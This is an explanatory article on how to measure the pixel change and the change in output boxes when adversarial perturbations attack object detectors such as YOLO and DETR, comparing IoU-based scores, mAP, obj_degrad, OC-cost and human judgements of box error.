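# Measuring image change and box change in adversarial attacks on object detectors

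## What is measured when a perturbed image misleads an object detector?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" or "bicycle". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels that causes errors in this list. In *Butterfly Effect Attack*, Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022) added slight noise to the left part of a street scene from KITTI, a dataset for research on automated driving. They did not change the right part, but YOLOv5, a widely used detector, then missed bicycles there.

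Judging an adversarial attack on an object detector requires two measurements. An *image distance* is any measure of how much the pixels changed, which is the size of the perturbation δ. A *box-change score* is any measure of how much the detector's output changed from its *clean prediction*, the output on the original image. Both suit digital perturbations that may alter the whole image. They are less suited to printed patches, which attackers do not try to hide and which are instead limited in size and shape. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) excludes patches from its comparison for that reason.

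### How a detector arrives at its boxes

The network inside a detector first produces far more boxes than needed. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on attacks against real-time detectors, describes the steps for YOLOv3. Each candidate box has a centre, a width, a height, a probability for every class, and an objectness score between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the box contains any object. The box's confidence is its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability. For example, a candidate with objectness 0.8 whose most probable class is bicycle, at 0.7, is a bicycle with confidence 0.56.

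A confidence threshold then removes the weak candidates. If the threshold is 0.5, the bicycle stays. If its class probability drops to 0.6, its confidence falls to 0.48 and it disappears from the output. A much larger fall in another candidate's confidence, from 0.95 to 0.55, removes nothing because 0.55 is still above the threshold. Small changes inside the network can therefore change the list of detections a lot, and large ones can change it little or not at all.

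The remaining boxes usually include many near-duplicates, which non-maximum suppression removes. *Daedalus* (2019) describes the usual procedure, which works within one class. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the boxes that are left. In a face-detection exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this reduces 60 raw detections to 2, one exactly on a face and the other within a couple of pixels of a face.

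The overlap limit is a compromise. *Weighted boxes fusion* (2019) shows a photograph of racehorses running side by side, where the procedure keeps the box around one horse and deletes those around its neighbours. Attackers can exploit the same procedure. The attack in *Daedalus* shrinks the candidate boxes until they no longer overlap, so many densely packed false detections are kept. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), most detectors built on convolutional networks still use the procedure, but YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the DETR family (detectors built on transformers) do not.

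### Overlap, and four kinds of error

An image classifier returns one label, so an attack on it either changes the label or fails. An attack on a detector might remove one box from a street scene, add two and slightly shift another. Scoring these changes requires a rule for matching new boxes to old ones, and nearly every rule in use relies on intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

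If a box of 100 by 100 pixels moves 20 pixels to the right, its old and new positions share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 ≈ 0.67. If the box also moves 20 pixels down, the shared area shrinks to 6,400, the combined area grows to 13,600, and the IoU falls to 0.47. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

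With a matching rule in hand, a detection can go wrong in four ways:

- **Vanishing**: an object in the clean prediction has no box any more.
- **Fabrication**: a box appears where there is no object.
- **Mislabelling**: the box stays where it was and its class changes.
- **Box shift**: the class is still right, but the box has moved or changed size.

Telling these apart requires numerical thresholds. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors on ordinary images, compares each detection with the ground truth, the boxes that human annotators drew. A detection with the wrong class and an IoU of at least 0.5 is a classification error. One with the right class and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error, and one whose IoU with every ground-truth box is at most 0.1 is a false alarm on background. *TIDE* has separate categories for boxes wrong in both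 class and place, for duplicates, and for objects missed entirely. Under these thresholds, the diagonal slide above (IoU 0.47) is an error and the sideways slide (0.67) is not, although a person would see that both boxes had moved.

Papers on attacks agree about three of the four effects, which are vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling. Chow and colleagues built attacks for each. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) covers the same attacks and specifies that mislabelling leaves the correct boxes in place. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) names these three as the common goals. Papers classify the fourth effect, box shift, differently. Winter and colleagues put an attack that only moves boxes under "other outputs", while *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions shrunken boxes under vanishing.

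Papers define "success rate" differently, so the percentages from the three attacks described here are not comparable. Winter and colleagues report that EBAD, a mislabelling attack, counts an image as a success if the victim object gets the target label at an IoU above 0.3. ASC, a vanishing attack, treats a prediction as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a threshold that varies by detector. Nguyen and colleagues cite another vanishing attack that succeeds only when every box in the image is gone, so removing nine boxes out of ten counts as a failure.

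Doan and colleagues also saw perturbations make a detector find an object it had previously missed, or drop a false alarm. A comparison with the clean prediction counts these effects as change, even though they bring the output closer to the ground truth.

### Precision, recall and mAP

The standard score for a detector over a whole test set is mean average precision (mAP), and most attack papers report how far it falls. Bolya and colleagues describe the calculation, which matches each ground-truth object to at most one detection. The detection must have the same class as the object and overlap it enough, usually with an IoU above 0.5. Matched detections are true positives and the rest are false positives. Precision is the share of detections that are true positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

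Suppose a test set contains four bicycles and a detector returns five bicycle boxes, with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, of which the 0.7 and the 0.5 are false. Going down the list, precision is 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75, 0.6 and recall is 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75. The usual convention replaces each precision with the highest precision at that recall or above, which gives a stepped curve with precision 1 up to recall 0.5, 0.75 up to recall 0.75, and 0 beyond that. The area under the curve is the average precision (AP), here 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. Averaging AP over all classes gives mAP. The COCO benchmark also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, so small box shifts that don't affect the score at 0.5 can still lower the average. Papers differ in which version they call "mAP". Nguyen and colleagues reserve the term for the average over thresholds, while Winter and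 colleagues compute theirs at 0.5 alone.

If an attack on the five boxes removes the 0.9 detection, AP drops from 0.69 to 0.42. If it instead adds one fabricated bicycle at confidence 0.95, AP drops to 0.48. Someone looking at the picture would notice a hundred fabricated bicycles at confidence 0.4, but these leave AP at exactly 0.69 because they all rank below the last true positive.

A near-zero mAP also doesn't show what kind of failure occurred. On the PASCAL VOC test images, Chow and colleagues reduced the mAP of one version of YOLOv3 from 83.43% to 0.31% with vanishing, 1.41% with fabrication and 4.58% with one form of mislabelling. Despite these similar scores, the outputs range from no boxes at all to an image crowded with false ones. Vanishing mainly lowers recall, while fabrication mainly lowers precision.

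Winter and colleagues separate the causes by adding two scores. The first is AP with all classes merged into one, which measures only how well the detector finds objects, and the second is the share of real objects that it both finds and labels correctly. On YOLOv3, EBAD cut the merged score by 19.5% and the labelling score by 51.0%, which is consistent with an attack that targets labels. All of these scores are still averages over a test set, and they require ground truth. For a single image, Doan and colleagues compare the boxes predicted on the perturbed image with those predicted on the clean one, using an objective based on IoU.

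### How far the image moved

Write the perturbation as a list of changes δ₁, …, δ_N, one for each colour value in the image. A norm turns the list into a single size:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of nonzero } \delta_i \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

Two further measures are the L2 norm in other clothes. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared changes. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts that average on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, where a higher figure means less change:

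$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MAX is the highest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary image file. Here are two perturbations of five values each, one concentrated and one spread out:

| Measure | (3, −4, 0, 0, 12) | (6, −6, 6, −6, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 5 |
| L1 | 3 + 4 + 12 = 19 | 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 5 = 29 |
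| L2 | √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13 | √(36 + 36 + 36 + 36 + 25) = 13 |
| L∞ | 12 | 6 |
| MSE | 169 / 5 = 33.8 | 169 / 5 = 33.8 |
| PSNR | 32.8 dB | 32.8 dB |

The two perturbations are equal in L2, MSE and PSNR. The concentrated one is twice as large in L∞ but smaller in L0 and L1. These differences matter when an attacker works under a *budget* ε, the largest perturbation allowed in a given norm. An L∞ budget of 8 allows only the spread-out perturbation, while an L0 budget of 4 allows only the concentrated one.

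Raw L2 values also depend on image size. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values, and changing each by one level out of 255 gives an L2 norm of 960, while changing just one value from 0 to 255 gives 255. An L2 figure is close to meaningless without the image dimensions, which is one reason to prefer MSE when images differ in size.

Papers also use different conventions to measure image change. Chow and colleagues state their L∞ budget as 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 levels out of 255. Nguyen and colleagues divide the squared error by height times width but not by the three colour channels, which triples the MSE of a colour image and lowers its PSNR by 4.8 dB. They also set MAX to the brightest value in the image, so if an image peaks at 128, its PSNR falls by another 6 dB. The measured change can exceed the stated ε. Winter and colleagues ran the OSFD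 attack with ε set to 5 and measured an L∞ norm of 7 on the finished images.

### Why one measurement is not enough

A large box change is interesting only when the image distance is small. Painting the whole image grey removes every object and gives the worst possible box-change score, but we learn nothing about the detector from it.

A small image distance does not guarantee a small change in the boxes. Doan and colleagues perturbed the right half of one KITTI picture and checked how two detectors' predictions changed on the left half. With YOLOv5, noise strong enough for a person to notice did not change those predictions. With DETR, very small noise shrank the box around a car. Across 25 trained copies of each detector and 16 images, DETR's predictions tended to degrade more, and with smaller perturbations. Doan and colleagues suspect the cause is DETR's attention mechanism, which links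 any region of the image to any other.

Equal limits on the image can go with very unequal results on a single type of detector as well. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) compares two attacks on detection transformers under the same L∞ budget. An earlier method leaves several objects detected, while the paper's own attack collapses the detections. Winter and colleagues held even more fixed by giving the same perturbed images to different detectors. OSFD images computed on YOLOv3 cut mAP by 92.6% on the detector FCOS and by 27.3% on DINO, a more recent transformer. (DINO faced only perturbations computed for other models, so this is weak evidence about how it would fare against an attack of its own.)

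The image change also has to be measured on the image that the detector receives. In another of their tests, DETR scored 13.23% mAP on images from AFOG, an attack on transformer detectors, and 66.56% after they resized the images to their original dimensions. If the image distance came from one version and the box change from the other, the two measurements together would not describe any attack that was tested.

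To call a perturbation "imperceptible" is to make a claim about what people can see, and a norm is only a proxy for that. Doan and colleagues minimise the L2 norm because a small perturbation should be hard for a person to notice. Chow and colleagues call an adversarial image "visually indistinguishable" from the original. They may well be right about their images, but somebody has to look at the images to confirm it, because no norm value can. When Winter and colleagues inspected samples from their benchmark, they found that the attack with the lowest L∞ norm was not the least visible. They recommend perceptual measures such as SSIM or LPIPS, which aim to follow human judgement. Their preference for LPIPS also relies on the original work on that measure, which found that distances between neural-network features agree with human judgements better than traditional measures do. They leave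 open the LPIPS score at which people start to see an attack.

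## How is the change in detected boxes on one image scored?

The score for an attack on a single photograph compares the boxes the detector outputs on the perturbed image with a reference list of boxes.

### Ground truth or clean prediction

Suppose a street scene contains four bicycles, and the detector finds three of them on the clean image and two of those three on the perturbed one. Compared with the ground truth, two of the four bicycles are missing, although the perturbation caused only one of the misses. Compared with the clean prediction, one of the three boxes is missing, which is the effect of the perturbation alone. But this second comparison ignores the fourth bicycle, which the detector missed on both images. If a detector misses a cyclist both before and after an attack, the comparison correctly shows no change, even though that miss may be the most dangerous error in the scene.

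Ground truth is also imperfect, because people draw the boxes. Nguyen, Rezatofighi and colleagues (2020), in *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?*, call annotations "approximate truths" and argue that a detector whose output is close to the annotation isn't necessarily close to the real scene. Two sets of annotations for the same images can differ a great deal. Prokhorov and Kalinin (2026), in *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport*, use two sets of boxes for ACNE04, a collection of photographs of faces with acne. The original set averages 13 boxes per image, while the second, whose annotators were told to mark more lesions, averages 27. A detection on a faint spot could therefore count as a false alarm against one set and as correct against the other.

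Using the clean prediction as the reference requires no human annotation. Doan and colleagues do this and assume that the clean prediction is correct, but it depends on the detector's confidence threshold. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, 2025) estimates a detector's accuracy without a reference, by checking how well its candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression agree with those that survive it. This does not measure how much the output changed. Where labels exist, the simplest approach is to compute the same score against both the labels and the clean prediction, which separates the detector's own mistakes from those the attack caused.

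### Averaging the best overlaps

Doan and colleagues call their score obj_degrad. The calculation is one loop inside another:

1. Set a running total to 0.
2. Take a box from the clean prediction and set its best overlap to 0.
3. Go through every box in the new output. If the class is the same, compute the IoU of the two boxes, and keep it if it is higher than the best overlap so far.
4. Add the best overlap to the running total, then return to step 2 with the next clean box.
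5. Divide the total by the number of clean boxes.

With B for the clean boxes and B′ for the new ones, the formula is:

$$\text{obj}_{\text{degrad}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \ \max_{b' \in B',\ \text{same class}} \text{IoU}(b, b')$$

The maximum is 0 if the new output has no box of that class. The result lies between 0 and 1. Despite its name, it falls as the damage grows.

For example, a detector might predict three boxes on the clean image. After the perturbation, the first box is unchanged, the second has shrunk to half its area within its old outline, and the third is gone. The best overlaps are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

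An advantage of this score is that it needs no IoU threshold. Nguyen, Rezatofighi and colleagues show why that matters with four imaginary detectors in a scene with five people. Detector A finds four people at an IoU of 0.8 each, B finds four at 0.55, C finds one at 1, and D finds all five at 0.3. A and B tie at a threshold of 0.5, but C ranks first at a threshold above 0.8 and D ranks first at one below 0.3. Averaging the overlaps over all five people gives A 0.64, B 0.44, C 0.2 and D 0.3, a ranking that doesn't depend on a threshold.

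The average merges different kinds of damage. Doan and colleagues report small perturbations that lower obj_degrad to about 0.6. Losing two of five boxes would produce that value, and so would shrinking all five to 60% of their area.

### Where obj_degrad fails

The outer loop runs over the clean boxes only, so an extra box can never lower the score. Adding a ghost (a fabricated box) to the example above leaves the score at 0.5. An attack that adds a hundred ghosts and leaves the clean boxes unchanged scores 1, which means "no change". This is odd, because Doan and colleagues list ghost objects among the failures they look for. They show one, a non-existent person on the left of a street scene where they had perturbed only the right.

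Nguyen, Rezatofighi and colleagues propose sanity tests that catch this sort of fault by checking whether a score correctly ranks box lists whose order nobody would dispute. In one test, list A has boxes for all three people present, with an IoU of 0.75, list B has a box for the only person present, with an IoU of 0.3, and list C is B plus a spurious box. Any sensible score should rank A above B and B above C. The average best overlap is 0.75 for A and 0.3 for both B and C, so it fails to rank B above C. A second pass that matches each new box to the clean box it overlaps most would reveal the spurious box.

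Because of the same gap, obj_degrad scores inconsistently when a perturbation improves the output. It does not change when the detector finds an object it had missed, but it falls when the detector drops a false alarm, just as it would if the detector lost a real object.

The loop also allows two clean boxes to match the same new box. For example, suppose two parked cars have boxes that measure 100 by 100 pixels and are offset by 20 pixels along one axis, so that their IoU is 0.67. If the perturbation removes one car's box, the other box is the best match for both, and the score is (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83 even though half the boxes are gone. This matters most in crowded scenes, where boxes overlap most.

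The formula doesn't include confidence. Doan and colleagues mention lower class scores among the effects they observed, but these don't change their measure until a box's score falls below the threshold and the box disappears.

If the clean prediction is empty, the last step divides by zero, so an attack that makes the detector report pedestrians on an empty road has no score. Because IoU is 0 for any two boxes that don't overlap, a box that moves just far enough to no longer overlap its old position counts the same as one that has vanished.

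### Generalised IoU

The last of these problems has a standard repair. Rezatofighi, Tsoi and colleagues, in *Generalized Intersection over Union*, extend IoU to boxes that do not touch. Their generalised IoU (GIoU) uses the smallest box C that encloses both boxes, and subtracts the share of C that neither box covers:

$$\text{GIoU} = \text{IoU} - \frac{|C| - |\text{union}|}{|C|}$$

GIoU is 1 for identical boxes and approaches −1 as two boxes move far apart relative to their size. It is never higher than IoU. For a box of 100 by 100 pixels that moves to the right:

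| Distance moved (pixels) | IoU | Enclosing area | GIoU | (1 − GIoU) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 12,000 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 0 | 25,000 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 900 | 0 | 100,000 | −0.80 | 0.90 |

IoU is the same in the last three rows. The final column shows GIoU rescaled to a distance between 0 and 1, which the next score uses.

The L2 norm used for pixel changes is less suitable for box movement, because pairs of boxes with the same norm can overlap by different amounts. Rezatofighi and colleagues draw three pairs of boxes for which the L2 norm of the difference in corner coordinates is the same, 8.41, while the IoU is 0.26, 0.49 and 0.65. The norm also grows with the size of the boxes, so the same relative shift would give a larger value for a car close to the camera than for a distant one. IoU and GIoU do not depend on scale.

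### Optimal Correction Cost

Fixing the other faults requires a score that matches boxes in the two lists one to one and penalizes any left over in either list. *JRDB* (2019), a benchmark for detecting people from a robot's point of view, reports one such score alongside average precision, a distance between two sets of boxes called OSPA-IoU. The score that suits attacks best is the Optimal Correction Cost (OC-cost), from *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2022). It measures how much correction would turn the detector's output into the reference. Otani and colleagues use ground truth as the reference, but the calculation works just as well with the clean prediction.

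The first step is to compute a cost for every pair of a new box i and a reference box j:

$$c_{ij} = \lambda \, \frac{1 - \text{GIoU}_{ij}}{2} + (1 - \lambda) \, \ell_{ij} \qquad\qquad \ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} (1 - p_i)/2 & \text{same class} \\ (1 + p_i)/2 & \text{different class} \end{cases}$$

Here p is the confidence of the new box, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much position counts relative to label. Higher confidence lowers a pair's penalty if the class is right and raises it if the class is wrong.

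The second step pairs new boxes with reference boxes using optimal transport, a method for finding the lowest-cost way to move goods from suppliers to customers. Each of the m new boxes supplies one unit, and each of the n reference boxes receives one. There is also a dummy supplier, which can supply up to n units, and a dummy customer, which can receive up to m. Moving a unit to or from a dummy has a fixed cost β. A new box matched to the dummy customer is an extra detection, and a reference box matched to the dummy supplier is a missed one.

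β is the penalty for leaving two boxes unmatched. If two real boxes are paired, the total includes their penalty c plus β for a unit that now passes between the two dummies. If both go to dummies instead, the total is 2β, so pairing gives a lower total whenever c is below β. The solver finds the set of pairs with the lowest total for the whole image.

The last step discards the dummy-to-dummy units and averages the rest:

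$$\text{OC-cost} = \frac{\text{sum of the paired costs} + \beta \times (\text{missed} + \text{extra})}{\text{pairs} + \text{missed} + \text{extra}}$$

(Anyone who implements this should know that the normalising formula in the 2022 paper sums over real boxes only. Its text describes an average over all the remaining units, as here, and Prokhorov and Kalinin write it out that way.)

### The same example with OC-cost

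This example uses λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the values that agreed best with the judgements of Otani and colleagues' annotators, and gives every new box a confidence of 0.9. A correct label then has a cost of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

- The unchanged box costs 0.025.
- The box that shrank to half its area has a GIoU of 0.5, because the old box encloses the new one exactly. It costs 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.15.
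- The lost box costs 0.6.

The average is 0.775 / 3 = 0.258. If a ghost of a different class also appears, well away from the lost object, the cost of pairing the two would be more than 0.6, so the ghost is paired with the dummy instead. The score then rises to (0.775 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.344. OC-cost therefore reflects the extra box, which obj_degrad cannot do.

But if the ghost has the same class as the lost object, pairing them adds at most 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525 to the total, however far apart they are. That is below 0.6, so the solver pairs them and treats the ghost as the lost object in a new place. The score is then at most (0.025 + 0.15 + 0.525) / 3 = 0.233, lower than without the ghost. So an attack that erases a pedestrian on the left and adds a false one on the far right gets a better score than one that only erases the pedestrian. At these settings, this can happen with any ghost whose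 confidence is above 0.6.

A lower β prevents it. With β = 0.3, the example has a cost of 0.158 without the ghost and 0.194 with a distant ghost of the same class. However, a box that keeps its position but takes the wrong label at confidence 0.9 has a cost of 0.475, so with β = 0.3 it counts as one missed object and one extra box instead of a mislabelled object. Otani and colleagues show this effect in their illustration of β and leave β and λ for the user to set. They suggest a smaller β where a task requires precise detections and a larger λ where position errors matter most.

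OC-cost also solves several of the smaller problems. One box cannot count for both parked cars, so the cost in that example is (0.025 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.31. OC-cost works when the clean prediction is empty, as long as the new output contains a box. For example, one ghost on an empty road gives a cost of 0.6. If a box stays in place while its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.55, its cost rises from 0.025 to 0.11.

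That last property causes a problem when the clean prediction is the reference. Identical output at confidence 0.9 has an OC-cost of 0.025 rather than 0, and a perturbation that only raises the confidences lowers the OC-cost. The easy remedy is to subtract the OC-cost of the clean prediction against itself and report the difference. Confidence also has no effect once a box is matched to the dummy, so an extra box adds as much to the OC-cost at confidence 0.51 as at 0.99.

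The cost for an image also has an upper limit of β, which is the cost of an output with no boxes. With a hundred false boxes of other classes added to the example, the cost is 0.590, almost the same as for an output with no boxes, although the detector still finds two of the three objects. The measure also counts all label errors equally, but Otani and colleagues point out that, for a self-driving system, labelling a car as a truck is a less serious mistake than labelling a person as a traffic light.

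Computing time is not much of an obstacle. Otani and colleagues needed about 22 seconds for the 5,000 images of the COCO validation set, or roughly 4 milliseconds per image, when the number of detections equalled the number of reference boxes.

### Why mAP suits single images poorly

Otani and colleagues argue against mAP using three invented detectors that look for ducks and donkeys in three images. Detectors A and B get the same mAP, although B returns nothing for two of the images. This can happen because mAP merges the detections from all images into one ranked list per class, which does not record which image a miss came from. Detector C finds only donkeys and adds many false detections, but these rank below the correct one and so do not change its mAP.

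Low-ranking false detections have just as little effect on average precision in real systems as in toy examples. *Multi-Person Pose Estimation Evaluation Using Optimal Transportation and Improved Pose Matching* (Moriki, Taketsugu and Ukita, 2026) studies programs that locate people's joints, a task that also uses average precision. Lowering one program's confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0 increased false detections from 564 to 33,383, yet average precision rose from 0.785 to 0.842. A fabrication attack could therefore appear to improve a detector when judged by this score.

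Otani and colleagues found a similar conflict in the VFNet detector. When they tuned its non-maximum suppression for mAP, it reached an mAP of 0.44 and an OC-cost, where lower is better, of 0.54. Tuning for OC-cost instead, without changing the network, lowered mAP to 0.37 and OC-cost to 0.26. The thresholds and suppression settings therefore need to be the same for the clean and perturbed images, or the score will reflect the change of settings as well as the effect of the attack.

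One can compute mAP for a single image by treating it as a test set of one. Otani and colleagues do this for comparison, and it deals with the problem of detector B, but the result is very coarse. Suppose the three boxes in the running example have the same class. If the shrunken box keeps slightly more than half its area, it passes an IoU threshold of 0.5 and the image scores 0.67. If it keeps slightly less, it fails and the image scores at most 0.33. A ghost whose class does not occur in the reference is not counted, because computing recall for that class would require dividing by zero.

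Average precision also matches detections to reference boxes greedily, starting with the most confident detection. For example, suppose two reference boxes, each 100 pixels wide, are at horizontal positions 0 and 54, and two detections of the same size are at 25 and −18. The detection at 25 is more confident and overlaps the first reference box slightly more than the second (0.60 against 0.55), so the greedy rule assigns it to the first. The other detection overlaps the first reference box at 0.69 but the second at only 0.16, so it is left without a match. A transport solver instead assigns the detection at 25 to the second reference box and the one at −18 to the first, which matches both with overlaps above 0.5.

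Despite these limits, mAP is still reasonable for its original purpose. Otani and colleagues say they do not want to replace it, and a developer who doesn't yet know how much a user will mind false alarms may prefer a score that doesn't require choosing a threshold. Scoring an attack on one image is a narrower task, which is to measure whether the boxes changed and by how much.

### Comparing two lists when neither is the truth

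Prokhorov and Kalinin adapt OC-cost to a case closer to this one, measuring how far two human annotators agree about an image when neither counts as correct. Their version keeps GIoU, the dummies and β but drops confidence. The label term is 0 for the same class and 1 for different classes. The score is now exactly 0 for identical lists and stays the same if the two lists are swapped. Both properties are useful for comparing a clean prediction with a perturbed one.

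The table shows all three scores applied to a clean prediction of three boxes, with λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 and confidence 0.9 throughout. An obj_degrad of 1 means no change, while higher values of the two transport costs mean more change. The distant ghost has a GIoU of −0.8 with the lost box.

| New output | obj_degrad | OC-cost | Cost without confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unchanged | 1 | 0.025 | 0 |
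| Three unchanged, one ghost | 1 | 0.169 | 0.150 |
| Two unchanged, one mislabelled in place | 0.67 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
| Two unchanged, one lost | 0.67 | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| One unchanged, one halved, one lost | 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.242 |
| One unchanged, one halved, one lost, ghost of another class | 0.5 | 0.344 | 0.331 |
| One unchanged, one halved, one lost, distant ghost of the lost class | 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.192 |
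| No boxes | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Dropping confidence does not solve the same-class ghost problem because, according to Prokhorov and Kalinin's analysis, pairing between boxes without labels depends on the ratio β/λ. At 0.5 or below, boxes must overlap to pair. Between 0.5 and 1, they can pair across a limited gap. Above 1, every real box can pair with every other at any distance, and the ratio here is 1.2.

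They also calculate how much the cost can vary once the numbers of boxes are fixed. If three unlabelled boxes become thirty at the settings above, at least 27 must be assigned to the dummy, and the cost lies between 0.54 and 0.59 wherever the boxes are. The score for a mass fabrication attack therefore depends almost entirely on the number of boxes.

To test the transport score, Prokhorov and Kalinin took real annotations, shifted the boxes by increasing amounts, and checked whether agreement fell at each step. They express the result as a rank correlation, where 1 means the order was always right. The transport score reached 0.998. Two common measures that rely on an IoU threshold each reached 0.790, because small shifts didn't change them and larger shifts had no further effect once they reached their minimum. Plain mean IoU, a close relative of obj_degrad, did nearly as well as transport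 at 0.993. Its weakness appeared only with extreme shifts of up to twice the box size, where it was zero on about 19% of the images, while the transport scores on those same images still ranged from about 0.20 to 0.47.

The simple average of overlaps may be adequate for attacks that only shift boxes moderately. The main reasons to use transport are ghosts, crowding and boxes that move clear of their objects. The evidence comes from artificial shifts of human annotations, though, not from the output of attacked detectors. Prokhorov and Kalinin also had no independent expert ratings of how serious each disagreement was.

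The choice of β remains open. Prokhorov and Kalinin derived one value from historical documents that several people had annotated. They compared box distances within the same page to those between different pages and arrived at β = 0.222 with λ = 1, which is far stricter than the ratio of 1.2 that Otani and colleagues chose. A box that shrinks to half its area has a distance of 0.25 from the original, slightly too far to be paired under the stricter value. The change would be scored as one vanished object and one fabricated one, although a person would probably see a single box that had become too small.

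## Do people judge box errors as overlap scores do?

Two boxes can have the same IoU with an object and look quite different. In *Humans Disagree with the IoU for Measuring Object Detector Localization Error* (2022), Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues ran four online surveys with more than 70 participants to find out which misplaced boxes people prefer and which they accept. The researchers made the boxes by altering the ground truth for COCO photographs instead of running a detector, so they could set the IoU exactly.

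### Too large, too small, or off to one side

Two of the surveys resized the box but kept its centre and proportions, so each IoU corresponds to one box that is too small and one that is too large. For an object of 100 by 100 pixels and an IoU of 0.5, the small box measures 71 by 71 pixels and cuts off the object's edges. The large box measures 141 by 141 pixels and contains the whole object and some background.

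In the first survey, participants saw 72 images and chose the small box, the large box, or "the size does not matter". At IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 they preferred the large box, whatever the size of the object. At 0.9 they had little preference, as expected when the edges of the two boxes are only about 5 pixels apart on a 100-pixel object.

The second survey used 96 images. It showed participants one box at a time and asked them to accept or reject it. Most accepted large boxes even at an IoU of 0.3, where the box has more than three times the area of the object. Most also accepted small boxes at 0.7 and 0.9, but at 0.5 only if the object was large. By contrast, a benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 rejects large boxes at 0.3 and treats large and small boxes at 0.5 alike.

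The other two surveys kept the box the same size and shifted it by a third of its width or height, which gives an IoU of 0.5. For asymmetrical objects, participants preferred the box that covered the front, and it was the only one that a majority accepted. For symmetrical objects, they mostly had no preference. Strafforello and colleagues suggest that people choose the part that helps them identify the object.

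The participants were members of research groups and the researchers' own peers, so they may not represent people who rarely see detector output. The position result also comes from only ten asymmetrical objects per survey.

When one box lies entirely inside the other, GIoU equals IoU, so obj_degrad and OC-cost give a too-small box and a too-large box the same score if their IoU is the same. The surveys suggest that people would mind a shrunken box, like the one around the car in Doan and colleagues' DETR example, more than an enlarged box with the same IoU. Anyone reporting an attack could show the difference by giving the signed change in box area next to the overlap score.

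### Small objects

If a box 16 pixels wide moves 4 pixels sideways, its IoU with its old position is 0.60. For a box 128 pixels wide, the same shift gives 0.94. In *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime*, Le Jeune and Mokraoui (2023) tested whether people penalize box errors on small objects as heavily as IoU does. They showed 75 participants aerial images with a green box around an object and a randomly shifted and deformed red box near it. The participants gave 3,136 ratings of the red box, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

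The average IoU was about 0.5 for every object size, but the mean rating was 3.41 for small objects (up to 32 pixels across), 3.16 for medium ones and 2.82 for large ones (over 96 pixels). Boxes rated 4 had an average IoU of 0.58 on small objects and 0.71 on large ones, but the gap nearly disappeared for boxes rated 5 (0.75 and 0.77). Halfway through, the researchers replaced the photographs with a black background. Participants answered about three seconds faster, but their average ratings barely changed.

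Le Jeune and Mokraoui propose a scale-adaptive IoU (SIoU), which raises IoU to a power that depends on the areas A₁ and A₂ of the two boxes:

$$\text{SIoU} = \text{IoU}^{\,p} \qquad\qquad p = 1 - \gamma \exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{A_1 + A_2}}{\sqrt{2}\,\kappa}\right)$$

With γ = 0.2 and κ = 64, SIoU raises an IoU of 0.5 to 0.56 for two boxes 16 pixels square and leaves it at 0.50 for two boxes 200 pixels square. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.701, compared with 0.674 for IoU. The gain is small, and the researchers chose the parameters to fit the same ratings. They also gave participants one example box per rating, with IoUs from 0.1 to 0.9, which probably pulled the ratings towards IoU. Object size affected the ratings anyway, which makes the effect more convincing.

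This tolerance doesn't seem to cover every kind of error. In the surveys by Strafforello and colleagues, participants accepted too-small boxes less often as the objects got smaller. Le Jeune and Mokraoui's random boxes mixed shifts with changes in size, so their averages can't show whether the tolerance covers both kinds of error.

People are also less consistent when they draw boxes around small things. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children working together, two annotators' boxes had a mean IoU of 0.89 on children's faces but 0.66 and 0.69 on their left and right hands. An attack that shifts the box around a child's hand to an IoU of 0.67 has therefore moved it about as far as a second annotator would have. *BREPS* (2026) collected 25,000 boxes from 2,500 people, 50 per image, and such data could show whether an attacked box still falls within the range of boxes people draw.

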